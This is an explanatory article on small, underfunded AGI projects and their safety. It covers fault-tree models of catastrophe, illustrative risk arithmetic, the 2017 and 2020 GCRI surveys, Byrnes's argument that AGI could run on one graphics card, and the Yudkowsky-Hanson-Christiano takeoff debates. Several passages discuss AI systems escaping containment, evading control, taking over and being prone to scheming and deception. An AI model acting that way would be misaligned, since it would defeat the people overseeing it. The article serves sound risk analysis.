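# Individuals and small independent teams building AGI: how a shortage or loss of funding affects safety

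## Small AGI projects and how a shortage of money could matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains at about human level or above. Large companies run the best-known attempts to build it, but individuals and small independent teams are also trying, some with very little money. A small AGI project is a person or an independent team of up to a few dozen people whose stated aim is to build AGI, whatever the budget.

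A small AGI team that cannot pay for testing or security may build something unsafe, but it may also lack the money to build anything powerful enough to do much harm.

### Basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A program that was superhuman only at breaking into computers would not be AGI, but it could still do great damage. A project may therefore fall well short of AGI and still build something harmful.

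Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model only over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the downloaded copies and that users can remove the safeguards.

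Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It can fail even in very modest systems. In an experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Alignment is one part of safety practice, which covers everything a developer does to prevent harm, including testing, security, outside review and rules for when to stop.

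Runway is the time until a project's money runs out at its present rate of spending. A team with $600,000 in the bank that spends $50,000 a month more than it earns has a runway of twelve months. Graham (2015), an investor in startups, found that half the founders he talked to did not know whether their company would become profitable on the money it had left. A research project with no product has no revenue, so only a new donor or investor can extend its runway. Runway hardly matters to a hobbyist with a day job and a home computer, because the project costs almost nothing and can go on for decades.

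### Few people, little money, independence

An AGI project can be small, independent or short of money without being all three, though people tend to picture a small project as a lone programmer without funds. A dozen well-known researchers can raise a very large sum before they have anything to sell. A volunteer project can have hundreds of contributors and no budget. A team of five inside a large company is small but not independent, and it can draw on the company's computers, lawyers and security staff.

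The traits matter for different reasons. A project with few people may have nobody whose job is to object, and one person can decide everything. A project with little money can buy little compute and little testing. An independent project has no parent company to press it for revenue, or to restrain it for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. An argument that small projects are dangerous because they are poor therefore does not apply to a rich one, whose dangers may have nothing to do with money.

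### What must go wrong for a catastrophe

Fault trees, which engineers use to assess the safety of nuclear power stations, suit this sort of problem. Engineers put the accident at the top and work down through the events that could cause it, joining them with logic gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, briefly describes the method.

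Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. The tree's AND gate joins six conditions. Superintelligence by self-improvement must be possible, somebody must build the starting system, and containment must fail. Humans must also fail to give the system safe goals, the system must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting on unsafe ones.

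A small project's product might be dangerous without being superintelligent, so a coarser version is enough here. A catastrophe happens only if the project reaches a dangerous capability, its safeguards fail, and nobody else contains the result.

A poorly funded project looks weakest on the condition about safeguards. Barrett and Baum list several ways a project can fail to give its system safe goals: nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the team makes an error in carrying it out, or an adversary interferes. Money helps a good deal against coding errors and intruders, since a team can hire people to look for both. It helps much less against a mistaken theory, which a rich laboratory can hold as firmly as a poor one. Barrett and Baum also allow for projects that use no containment because the developers cannot provide it, think it would not work, or want their system to gain the upper hand.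 Only the first of these reasons has much to do with the budget.

Discussions of lone developers can easily overlook whether others could contain the AI. A cloud provider could cut off a runaway program, and other AI systems could restrain it, which Barrett and Baum call AI enforcement. How well a small project's system could evade these controls depends on how capable it is compared with other systems at the time. A system that would have been alarming five years earlier may be unremarkable by the time a small team builds it.

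Bengio and colleagues name similar factors for loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The system needs sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. Their list concerns what the AI system does, but a small project could also cause harm by giving a capable, obedient system to someone who means harm. "Safeguards fail" has to cover that case too.

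### Four routes from lack of money to danger

Most obviously, a team short of money might skip safety work. Testing, security and outside review take staff time and compute, and they add nothing to a demonstration. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists failure to invest in safety research among the causes of accidents in AI organisations, along with leaks and theft. Security is probably the hardest of these for a poor team to provide. Bengio and colleagues think that protecting weights against the most capable attackers would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and that private companies may lack the resources to do it alone. Some precautions cost little, though, such as keeping a system off the internet, not publishing its weights, or stopping work on it.

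Running low on money can also rush a release. Suppose a team has four months of money left and a proper round of tests takes three. Testing would use up most of the time the team has to find a customer or an investor, so the team would be tempted to release first. The decision-makers' state of mind can make this worse. *Advice for Companies With Less Than 1 Year of Runway* (Caldwell, 2015) calls managing one's own psychology, which can swing between anxiety and irrational optimism, the hardest part of the situation. Founders who are about to lose everything also have a financial reason to gamble, since they have little more to lose. This pressure resembles a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut safety precautions to get ahead of one another, but it can arise without competitors. If the team rushes out an open-weight model, it cannot withdraw the model after release.

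A project's closure can create risks even if its own safety practice was excellent. A creditor may sell its assets, including weights and data, to the highest bidder. A former employee may keep a copy of the weights, and researchers take what they know to their next employer, who may be less careful. The closest discussion in the literature is by Bengio and colleagues, who consider stolen weights. They expect these to carry risks like those of open-weight models, possibly with none of the mitigations, because a thief has no reputation or business to protect. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. A lawful buyer, unlike a thief, may have a reputation to lose. The danger also depends on how capable the model is, and many failed projects will have nothing worth taking.

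Finally, a new funder may change the project's purpose. A team with two months of money left is in no position to refuse the funder's terms, which might include a product deadline, a military customer or the end of a promise to publish safety results. New money can also let the team build more capable systems than it could afford before. But funders can also restrain risky projects. Barrett and Baum suggest review boards that would assess such projects and could advise funders to stop supporting them. These boards would have influence over a team that depends on grants, but very little over one that funds itself.

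### Less money also buys less capability

The high cost of building powerful AI counts against all four routes. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A project with a few hundred thousand dollars cannot do that, however reckless it is, and a project that goes bankrupt may simply end.

Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that in a given year a small project has a 2% chance of reaching a dangerous capability, that its safeguards would then fail with a chance of 50%, and that the rest of the world would then fail to contain the result with a chance of 10%. The chance of disaster is the product:

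0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% a year.

If the project then loses most of its money, the chance that its safeguards fail might rise from 50% to 90%, while the chance that it reaches a dangerous capability falls to 0.5%. The product is 0.45%, less than half of what it was, so in this example the world is safer even though the safety work has collapsed. Worse safeguards alone could not have outweighed such a large fall in the chance of reaching a dangerous capability, because a 50% chance of failure can at most double.

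The conclusion reverses if a project's capability depends little on its own money. Open-weight models let people with few resources build on systems that others paid to train. If an underfunded team can start from a downloaded model, the shortage might lower its chance of reaching a dangerous capability only from 2% to 1.8%. If its safeguards then fail 90% of the time, the chance of both happening rises to about 1.6%. A shortage of money therefore adds to the danger only where it weakens safeguards and containment by a larger factor than it reduces capability. So how much capability a team can get on a small budget, including from models others trained, matters at least as much as how careful the team is.

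### Many projects at once

A risk of 0.1% a year sounds small, but there is more than one small project. Take 70 of them, again as an invented example, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster and each independent of the others. The chance that a given project causes none is 0.999, and the chance that all 70 cause none is 0.999 multiplied by itself 70 times. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

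1 − 0.999<sup>70</sup> ≈ 0.068, or about 6.8% a year.

It comes to about 50% over ten years at the same rate. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point. They write that when many actors hold a dangerous technology, "it only takes one", and the least risk-averse group may determine the outcome for everyone. Their example is a well-meaning research team that publishes an AI system with biological capabilities to speed up progress in medicine, which also makes the system available to anyone who wants a weapon.

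The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that the projects' risks are independent. People on small projects read the same papers, rent the same kinds of chips and download the same models, so they probably face the same obstacles. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that any cheap route to a dangerous system exists, and that each of the 70 projects has a 1% yearly chance of disaster if it does and no chance if it doesn't. Each project's overall yearly risk is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one disaster in a year falls to about 5.1%. The ten-year figure changes far more. It cannot rise above 10%, however many projects there are, because there is a 90% chance that no such route exists. If the route has only a 1% chance of existing, but would give each project a 10% yearly chance of disaster, the one-year figure drops to about 1%.

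An obstacle shared by all the projects makes a disaster somewhere less likely, but when it disappears, perhaps because somebody publishes a method or releases a strong open-weight model, it disappears for all of them at once. Several failures might then happen close together, when the means of containing them are already in use.

None of these inputs is based on data. Barrett and Baum declined to put probabilities into their tree because so many of the quantities were highly uncertain. Ten years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still found analyses of catastrophic AI risk hard to use directly for decisions such as where to set a risk threshold. The 6.8% shows why a small risk that many people run at once shouldn't be dismissed, but it is not an estimate of the actual risk.

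### Where earlier classifications put small groups

Classifications of AI catastrophes are mostly not based on the size of the developer. Hendrycks and colleagues list four sources of risk: malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents, and AI systems that escape control. A small project could fall under any of them.

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) classified the risks by how powerful the AI is and by which agent, if any, causes the catastrophe. Power ranges from the narrow systems of their day to an AI that controls the planet and beyond. The cause can be people, the AI, several agents in conflict, or no agent at all. They divided human agency into error, terror and "rational" risk-taking. Terror includes hackers, doomsday cults and states that build AI weapons. They thought the risk-takers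 were probably the owners of large AI companies who put profit before safety.

That leaves no obvious place for a well-meaning small team that takes a risk. Yet Turchin and Denkenberger's example of "rational" risk-taking is a scientist who runs a dangerous experiment because success would bring fame, which fits a lone AGI developer at least as well as a company owner. They put "rational" in quotation marks because such a person weighs only the risk of a single experiment and forgets how many others are making the same calculation, a problem that the 70 projects illustrate.

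Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that there were around ten main players, about 100 groups or startups dedicated to AGI, and probably thousands of individuals. They said the number of teams was hard to estimate because many AGI projects are personal or secret. They also supposed that some 100 teams would all reach AGI within two years of each other, evenly spaced, which puts about seven days between one success and the next. The even spacing is a simplifying assumption, but one would expect the successes to cluster if the same obstacles hold everyone back.

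## Surveys of AGI projects in 2017 and 2020: motives, size and attention to safety

Turchin and Denkenberger's figure of around 100 groups and startups working on AGI was a guess. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation that studies threats to civilisation, has twice tried to count them. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, identified 45 active projects. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, identified 72. The field had hardly grown between the two surveys. The second count was higher mainly because the search was more thorough, and most of the projects it added were very small.

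### Finding the projects

According to GCRI, Baum's sources included eleven earlier technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings, two online lists and a series of keyword searches. Fitzgerald and colleagues added newer issues of the journal and newer conference proceedings. They also searched Crunchbase, a company database, and GitHub, a code-sharing site, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. Both surveys used only openly published material.

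The researchers then described each project by seven attributes: type of institution, openness of source code, military connections, countries, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. Categorising a project from its website text takes judgement. Fitzgerald and colleagues call their method interpretive, and they corrected six entries from the first survey as errors or oversights.

The wider 2020 search found 39 projects that were missing from the 2017 list of 45, and 24 of these had already existed in 2017. Counting one more that had since stopped, at least 70 projects were active in 2017. Baum had found all six projects with more than about 30 full-time staff, but only 13 of the 28 smallest. The second search probably missed some small projects too, and Fitzgerald and colleagues treat its total of 72 as a lower bound.

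Of the 72 projects, 39 were at least partly in private companies and 15 at least partly in universities. Seven had no institutional affiliation, and all seven were in the smallest size band. Thirty-three projects published their source code, and another five shared it on request. If anything, the smallest projects were less open than the rest, since 12 of the 30 published code, compared with 21 of the other 42.

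Of the 70 projects active in 2017, 57 were still active in 2020. This count is generous because it includes any project that had shown public activity since the start of 2018, even if it had closed by the time of the survey, such as Uber AI Labs, which Uber had just shut down. Most of the other 13 had gone quiet without explanation. Microsoft bought and absorbed Maluuba, a company in Montréal, and two projects stopped when their leaders retired or left. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not cite lack of money as the reason for any of the 13, but they worked without financial records and might not have known.

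### Size and attention to safety

The researchers assigned projects to the five size bands mainly by full-time staff, but also considered funding, part-time help, publications and technical achievements. They used four categories for safety. "Active" projects make dedicated efforts on AGI safety, "moderate" ones acknowledge the issue but make no such efforts, and "dismissive" ones argue that the concerns are wrong. Projects are "unspecified" if the researchers could not tell from public sources.

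Fitzgerald and colleagues reported size and safety separately, but their entries for the individual projects make it possible to combine the two:

| Size band | Full-time staff (approx.) | Projects | Active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 30 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 19 |
| Small-medium | 5 to 15 | 23 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
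| Medium-large | 30 to 50 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | | 72 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 38 |

The first three bands roughly match a small AGI project of a few dozen people, though some teams in them belonged to governments or to companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Facebook.

Four of the 30 smallest projects (13%) were active on safety, compared with 14 of the other 42 (33%). The rate differed less among the larger projects, at 30% for teams of about five to fifteen people and 37% for teams above that size. If the 18 active projects were distributed at random among all 72, four or fewer would fall among the 30 smallest about 5% of the time, so the gap is notable but is not strong evidence of a link between size and attention to safety.

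A bigger problem is that 38 of the 72 projects are in the "unspecified" column. If all of them were privately doing safety work, 77% of the smallest projects and 79% of the others would have been active on safety, and the gap would nearly disappear. That is very unlikely, but the data don't rule it out.

A tiny project may say nothing about safety because it publishes little about anything. Thirteen of the 30 smallest projects stated no goal for their AGI, compared with five of the other 42. But the gap in safety activity is nearly as wide when only projects that stated a goal are counted. Three of the 17 smallest were active on safety, compared with 13 of the 37 others.

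The safety categories are based on what people wrote about safety, and only occasionally on what they did about it, so a project can be rated "active" on very little evidence. Cognitive Science & Solutions, a two-founder American company, received that rating because its website described its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Susaro, another of the four, promised an unprecedented degree of built-in safety, while its founder, Richard Loosemore, had written that AGI doomsday scenarios were logically incoherent. Charles Simon of Brain Simulator II had written a book chapter on the threats from AGI and concluded that people should proceed cautiously, but his project was rated only "moderate". The Binary Neurons Network received the same rating, though its Russian developer, Ilya Shishkin, wrote that AI is certainly unsafe, that it would see through any attempt to instil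 something in it, and that our only hope is for it to take pity on us. Among the larger projects, GoodAI in Prague reported a dedicated safety team.

The surveys also don't isolate the effect of money. They include funding in their size bands but give no separate budget figures, so a project in the smallest band might be poor or might just have few staff. Money doesn't guarantee attention to safety, either. The European Commission had committed $1 billion over ten years to the Human Brain Project, a brain-simulation programme, but Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public engagement with AGI safety there or at Blue Brain, its large sister project. Both were academic, and academic projects tended to treat AGI as an intellectual problem and to pay less attention to safety.

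### What the builders said they wanted

Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted the projects' stated goals into six types. Humanitarian goals, meaning a benefit to humanity as a whole, were the most common, with 38 projects. Twenty-six projects had intellectual goals, wanting AGI as an achievement in itself or as a tool for discovery. Five had transhumanist goals, hoping to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI. Three projects sought profit, three sought animal welfare and three sought to protect ecosystems. Eighteen projects stated no goal, and 19 stated more than one.

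Companies mostly said they wanted to help humanity, and universities to advance knowledge. The tiny projects had more varied goals. WILLIAM, a Ukrainian nonprofit, wanted help to end suffering permanently. NDEYSS, an anonymous GitHub project, aimed to create a race of conscious beings that would live in virtual space or in robot bodies. Xephor Solutions, an Austrian company, wanted to help its customers become leaders in innovation, which was classified as a profit goal.

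Only three projects stated a profit goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. This is partly because the researchers counted explicit statements, not context, so a company could advertise AGI products without being recorded as having a profit goal. Cognitive Science & Solutions had a web page about business opportunities and making money from its technology, but the researchers recorded its goals as unspecified. Some companies may have wanted profit only as a means to something else, and GoodAI and Vicarious, a robotics company in San Francisco, explicitly rejected it as their aim. But a website is also an advertisement, and few people would announce there that they were building AGI to become rich or powerful. No project in either survey stated a military goal or a wish to benefit its builders personally.

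The purpose of an AGI can also differ from the reason a person builds it. Intelligent Artifacts, an American company, wrote of improving business, humanity and the world, and added that building a true AGI was "just plain fun". The researchers recorded the humanitarian goal because they had no category for fun. Marek Rosa, the computer-game entrepreneur who leads GoodAI, had wanted to build AGI since he was 15. Enjoyment, curiosity and ambition are probably important to people who work alone for years without pay, but the survey's categories only partly capture these motives. The researchers would most likely have classed Turchin and Denkenberger's fame-seeking scientist as a humanitarian or an intellectual.

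### Whether good intentions lower the risk

Barrett and Baum list six conditions for catastrophe, and none concerns the builder's motive. One is that humans fail to make the AI's goals safe, and a kind person who does not know how to make them safe fails just as an indifferent one does. Good intentions can help only by changing what the builder does, for instance by leading a team to spend more time on safety, wait, or turn down a dangerous customer.

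In the 2020 data, a humanitarian goal went with attention to safety among the larger projects but not among the 30 smallest. Counting active and moderate projects together, 15 of the 25 larger projects with a humanitarian goal engaged with safety, against five of the 17 without one. Among the smallest, the figures were four of 13 and six of 17. The numbers are small, and a lack of people and money for safety work doesn't quite explain the difference, because acknowledging a risk on a web page costs nothing and would have counted as "moderate". Many of the tiny projects may not have thought about AGI safety, or may not have believed that they would get far enough for it to matter.

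Three of the four projects that dismissed safety concerns stated humanitarian goals. One of them, Cerenaut Research in Australia, argued that warnings about distant catastrophes drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing.

A wish to help can encourage haste. ORBAI, a small American company founded in 2018, intended to reach AGI by 2025. On its mission page, it described AGI as the only way to bring justice and prosperity, and warned that civilisation would otherwise be in its last millennium. Anyone who believes such an argument will see every year of delay as harmful. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no statement from ORBAI on safety. Generosity can also lead to wide release. Dave Shapiro, who created the open-source project MARAGI, wanted to make AGI available to everyone through something like an app store. By contrast, Big Mother, a British nonprofit with volunteers in several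 countries, expected to work for 50 to 100 years, and longer if safety required it. Such patience is easier for volunteers because they don't have to worry about money running out.

Fitzgerald and colleagues are more hopeful about motives across the field. They cite a game-theoretic model by Armstrong and others (2016) in which competing projects cut back on safety more when each strongly prefers its own AGI to anyone else's. If most projects want to benefit humanity, each should care less about who builds AGI first. This depends on how much they trust one another, because two teams with that goal can still disagree about what would benefit humanity, or each believe that only its own design is safe.

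Lack of competence, like lack of money, at least limits the harm a well-meaning builder can do. The smallest projects in the survey appeared to be one person's part-time hobby, while the largest had more than 100 full-time staff and extensive computing resources. Fitzgerald and colleagues used size as a rough measure of ability to build AGI. They suggested that a few large projects might account for much of the progress, but did not rule out that a small, underfunded group might get lucky.

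### Gaps in the surveys

The most important gap concerns deep learning, in which many-layered artificial neural networks learn from data. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that did only deep learning unless the developers explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one. OpenAI and DeepMind had said so and were included. Many of the smallest projects on the list were trying something else, such as simulated animals, logical reasoning systems or new kinds of artificial neuron. Deep learning has since produced the world's most capable AI systems, including the open-weight models that a small team can now download. A programmer who adapts such a model at home in 2026 has little in common with most of the 30 smallest projects of 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues recognised the problem at the time, writing that the field would look substantially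 different if AGI could come from deep learning.

Their list also misses projects that had no public presence. Six projects active in 2017 became public only later, and the researchers thought a similar number might be hidden in 2020. They searched only in English, which may partly explain why they found just five projects led from China. They also excluded 39 organisations that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of it. Most of these were small companies, and some may have used the term to attract attention. The number of small projects therefore depends heavily on how much evidence of work a survey requires.

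### What became of the small projects

A few of the smallest projects were already in decline when the survey came out. Gunnar Newquist ran Brain2Bot, an American company that wanted to build machines with intuition and emotion, from 2015 to 2019. Srikanth Srinivas founded Astrum in Canada in 2019 to achieve AGI within a decade, then took a job at Scale AI, which may have left Astrum with no full-time staff. Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI is a mathematical theory of general intelligence, was on leave from his university to work at DeepMind. Most of the 2017 researchers at Animats, a university project modeled on animal intelligence, seemed to have left.

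In Ireland, Răzvan Flavius Panda's company Fairy Tale Artificial General Intelligence Solutions was dissolved in March 2020, two and a half years after it was set up. Its GitHub page stayed active, and Panda still described himself there as self-employed. A project that one person can carry on at home may continue after its company closes.

These histories are consistent with the concern that people will take their knowledge from a failed project to a new employer, although the new employers here were larger and better funded, not more careless. None of the projects seems to have left behind a system that anyone needed to contain.

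GCRI's record of the 30 smallest projects ends in 2020, so it doesn't show how many were still running, had been sold or had closed by 2026. A lack of visible activity would also be hard to interpret. For example, Mohammadreza Alidoust founded AGI Brain in Iran in 2009, but the project showed activity only in 2018 and 2019.

No later survey of the same kind seems to have appeared. The nearest is Javaheri (2024), *AGI Research*, a briefing for the investment-data firm PitchBook, which listed 74 venture-backed AGI research companies in October 2024. This total is not very comparable with the 72 projects counted in 2020, because the list includes only companies with investment and so leaves out hobbyists and most university groups. It also doesn't cover the companies' motives or safety practices. The median deal over the previous twelve months was worth $101.8 million.

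Besides OpenAI and DeepMind, two companies from the 2020 survey appear in Javaheri's tables, neither in the smallest band. Sanctuary AI, the Canadian robotics company whose co-founder had said AGI was no threat to humanity, had raised $118.7 million. Akin, an Australian company that was building AI companions and had acknowledged some risks from AGI, had raised $3.6 million.

Research on safety practice has concentrated on the largest developers. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports what 51 experts thought AGI laboratories should do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) reviews 80 safety papers, all from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

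## The argument that a small team could build AGI on one graphics card

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that the smallest AGI projects could be dangerous even though a hobbyist with a home computer cannot train anything like the large language models behind ChatGPT, which learn by predicting enormous amounts of text. Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies what AI modelled on the brain would be like. He expects a small group to find a new kind of AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years, or much less, on very little hardware. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. If he is right, a project's lack of money gives the rest of the world very little protection.

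### From the brain to a graphics card

The argument starts from the human brain. The world's 8 billion people have brains of more or less one design, and with them humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes attributes most of this ability to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he sees as a fairly uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building the brain must fit into the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. So a compact, general learning method must exist, even though nobody yet knows how it works.

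Byrnes thinks language models lack this method. They get almost all their power from imitating what people have written, which gives them abilities quickly but keeps them near the limit of existing human knowledge. He argues that a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any, whereas children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. One reader cited a 2017 experiment in which simulated agents developed a simple language of their own. Byrnes answered that the experiment did not bear on his point because those agents were not language models and did not learn by imitation.

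His figure for hardware is a guess that one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics card in a high-end home computer, would be enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. He had worked out the running cost in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections between neurons, and each carries a signal somewhere between once a second and once every ten seconds. Allowing one FLOP per signal gives

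10<sup>14</sup> × (0.1 to 1) × 1 = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second.

Byrnes suspects that the real requirement is perhaps 100 times lower, because a programmer who understood the brain's method would not need to simulate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers without simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card on sale at the time, performs about 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one such card would be enough to run human-level AGI.

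That estimate applies three years after the method becomes widely known, when people have had time to make it efficient. The first working version could need far more. Training on one card also looks optimistic. Twenty years of human learning at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second comes to about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which would take 24 years on the RTX 4090. To finish in months, the method would have to use much less compute than the brain's upper bound or learn from much less experience. Byrnes expects such savings, but he also expects researchers to use at least ten data-centre chips. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, ten chips could do the same computation in about ten weeks, which a small company could easily afford. One commenter, using a higher estimate of a human lifetime's compute, put its cost at about $200,000 in 2025 and falling.

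Other estimates of the hardware needed are much higher. At the time of the 2023 essay, the median estimate of 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, equal to the output of about 3,600 gaming cards. Jacob Cannell, who has written on the same question, thought that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required. Byrnes had guessed that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of information, but he raised this ceiling to 100 in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A gaming card's memory does not hold 100 gigabytes, but Byrnes kept his 75% estimate. Memory is probably the weakest part of the claim about a single card, though a small team could still afford ten cards.

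The last step is an estimate of the labour required. Once the new method does anything that looks like progress towards AGI, Byrnes expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. That is at most two years' work for fifteen people. He reads *AI 2027*, a scenario which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, as putting millions of person-years into the same gap. His analogy is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He argues that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, and getting it well past that level takes little more. His estimate excludes the search for the method, on which people have already spent decades and billions of dollars. He thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away (2030 to 2050, counting from 2025), but admits that nobody knows.

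### The brain in a box in a basement

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a similar scene in a 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he imagined a team much like the AGI projects of the day adding a few deep insights of its own to the published ones and building, in its basement, an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He called this a "brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had stolen, and guessed that it would take about ten more big insights. Yudkowsky belonged to the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit, and hoped to build such an AI himself. The institute planned to keep its most important insights private while hoping everyone else would publish theirs.

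Byrnes leaves out the part of Yudkowsky's story in which the AI becomes superintelligent by improving itself. He thinks an AI able to do excellent AI research would already be good at everything else, so the critical step would be over.

Yudkowsky's opponent was the economist Robin Hanson, and they had been arguing about this since at least 1998. In a message that year, *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) quoted Hanson's objection to the idea that a half dozen big insights account for most progress in AI. If they did, Hanson wrote, they would fit on a page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He said that becoming good in practice took years of reading and experience. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson argued in a 2008 debate that the AI revolution would be gradual, with each invention making the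 next one possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

After the 2011 debate, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to vast knowledge and computing resources, and only in small part to new designs. He thought it "quite unlikely" that one team's design could take it from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Later developments in AI supported Hanson's view more clearly than the vote did, since language models grew powerful through huge amounts of data and compute at large companies. Byrnes responds that language models are the wrong kind of AI to judge by.

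Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a different case for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky goes through passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will have a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. He predicted that world output would double over four years before it ever doubled in one. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of our impact. Christiano had already addressed this example in the essay, arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make every version of a product useful. Yudkowsky thought this explained too little. He pointed out that AlphaGo added only a little to existing technology but still broke the trend in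 how well computers played Go.

A small project's chance of causing a disaster depends a good deal on whether other strong AI systems already exist when it builds its own. Christiano expects that there would be many, mostly owned by richer groups, and these might contain the project's system. Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect that no comparable systems would exist to contain it.

### Objections and replies

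One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden leap that could have come years earlier, but he says it does happen, citing wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He adds that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

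Byrnes agrees that a new method would be a kind of machine learning, but disagrees with people who call it "just" another kind. Existing algorithms already differ in how much performance they get from a given amount of compute, and he expects the new method to differ from them far more. He also expects the new systems to be much harder to align and more prone to scheming and deception.

He flatly predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever data, training or supporting software people add, so he rejects the objection that they will get there first. In the essay, he supports this prediction only with his remarks on imitation. When a reader pressed him, he said he was reluctant to argue the point with people racing to build superintelligence, because he would rather they kept working on the wrong thing.

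Byrnes doubted that AI agents would discover the new method. He expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines and programming libraries, and not to become autonomous researchers. If agents did discover it, the method would be the next step in a process that AI companies are already managing, but he added that somebody would still have to deal with the dangerous system the agents had found.

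His view that language models belong in the same class as search engines looks weaker in December 2026 than in June 2025. At the time, one reader who works a lot with mathematics complained that when asked for a nontrivial proof, OpenAI's o3 model gave something like a disguised proof that 2 + 2 = 5 at least 95% of the time. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs, and scored high enough for a gold medal. Another reader pointed out that language models were completing longer and longer tasks, and AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

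Neither achievement passes Byrnes's own test, which is to write a business plan, found a company and bring its revenue to $1 billion a year without human help. He told one reader that he expected language models to still be incapable of this in 25 years. A system could be brilliant at proofs, which a computer can check, and still be poor at running a company, which involves years of problems that nobody specified in advance. When another reader objected that nearly all humans would fail the test, Byrnes replied that he meant it as an example of something AI was obviously far from doing, not as a definition of AGI. Because the test is so demanding, AI could also improve a great deal without contradicting his premise.

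The progress matters to small projects even if the premise still holds. If AI agents can do original research, the companies that can afford to run the most agents will probably search for a new method fastest. But a small team can rent the same agents, so it may no longer need a rare genius to find the missing insight.

### Would a weaker version come first?

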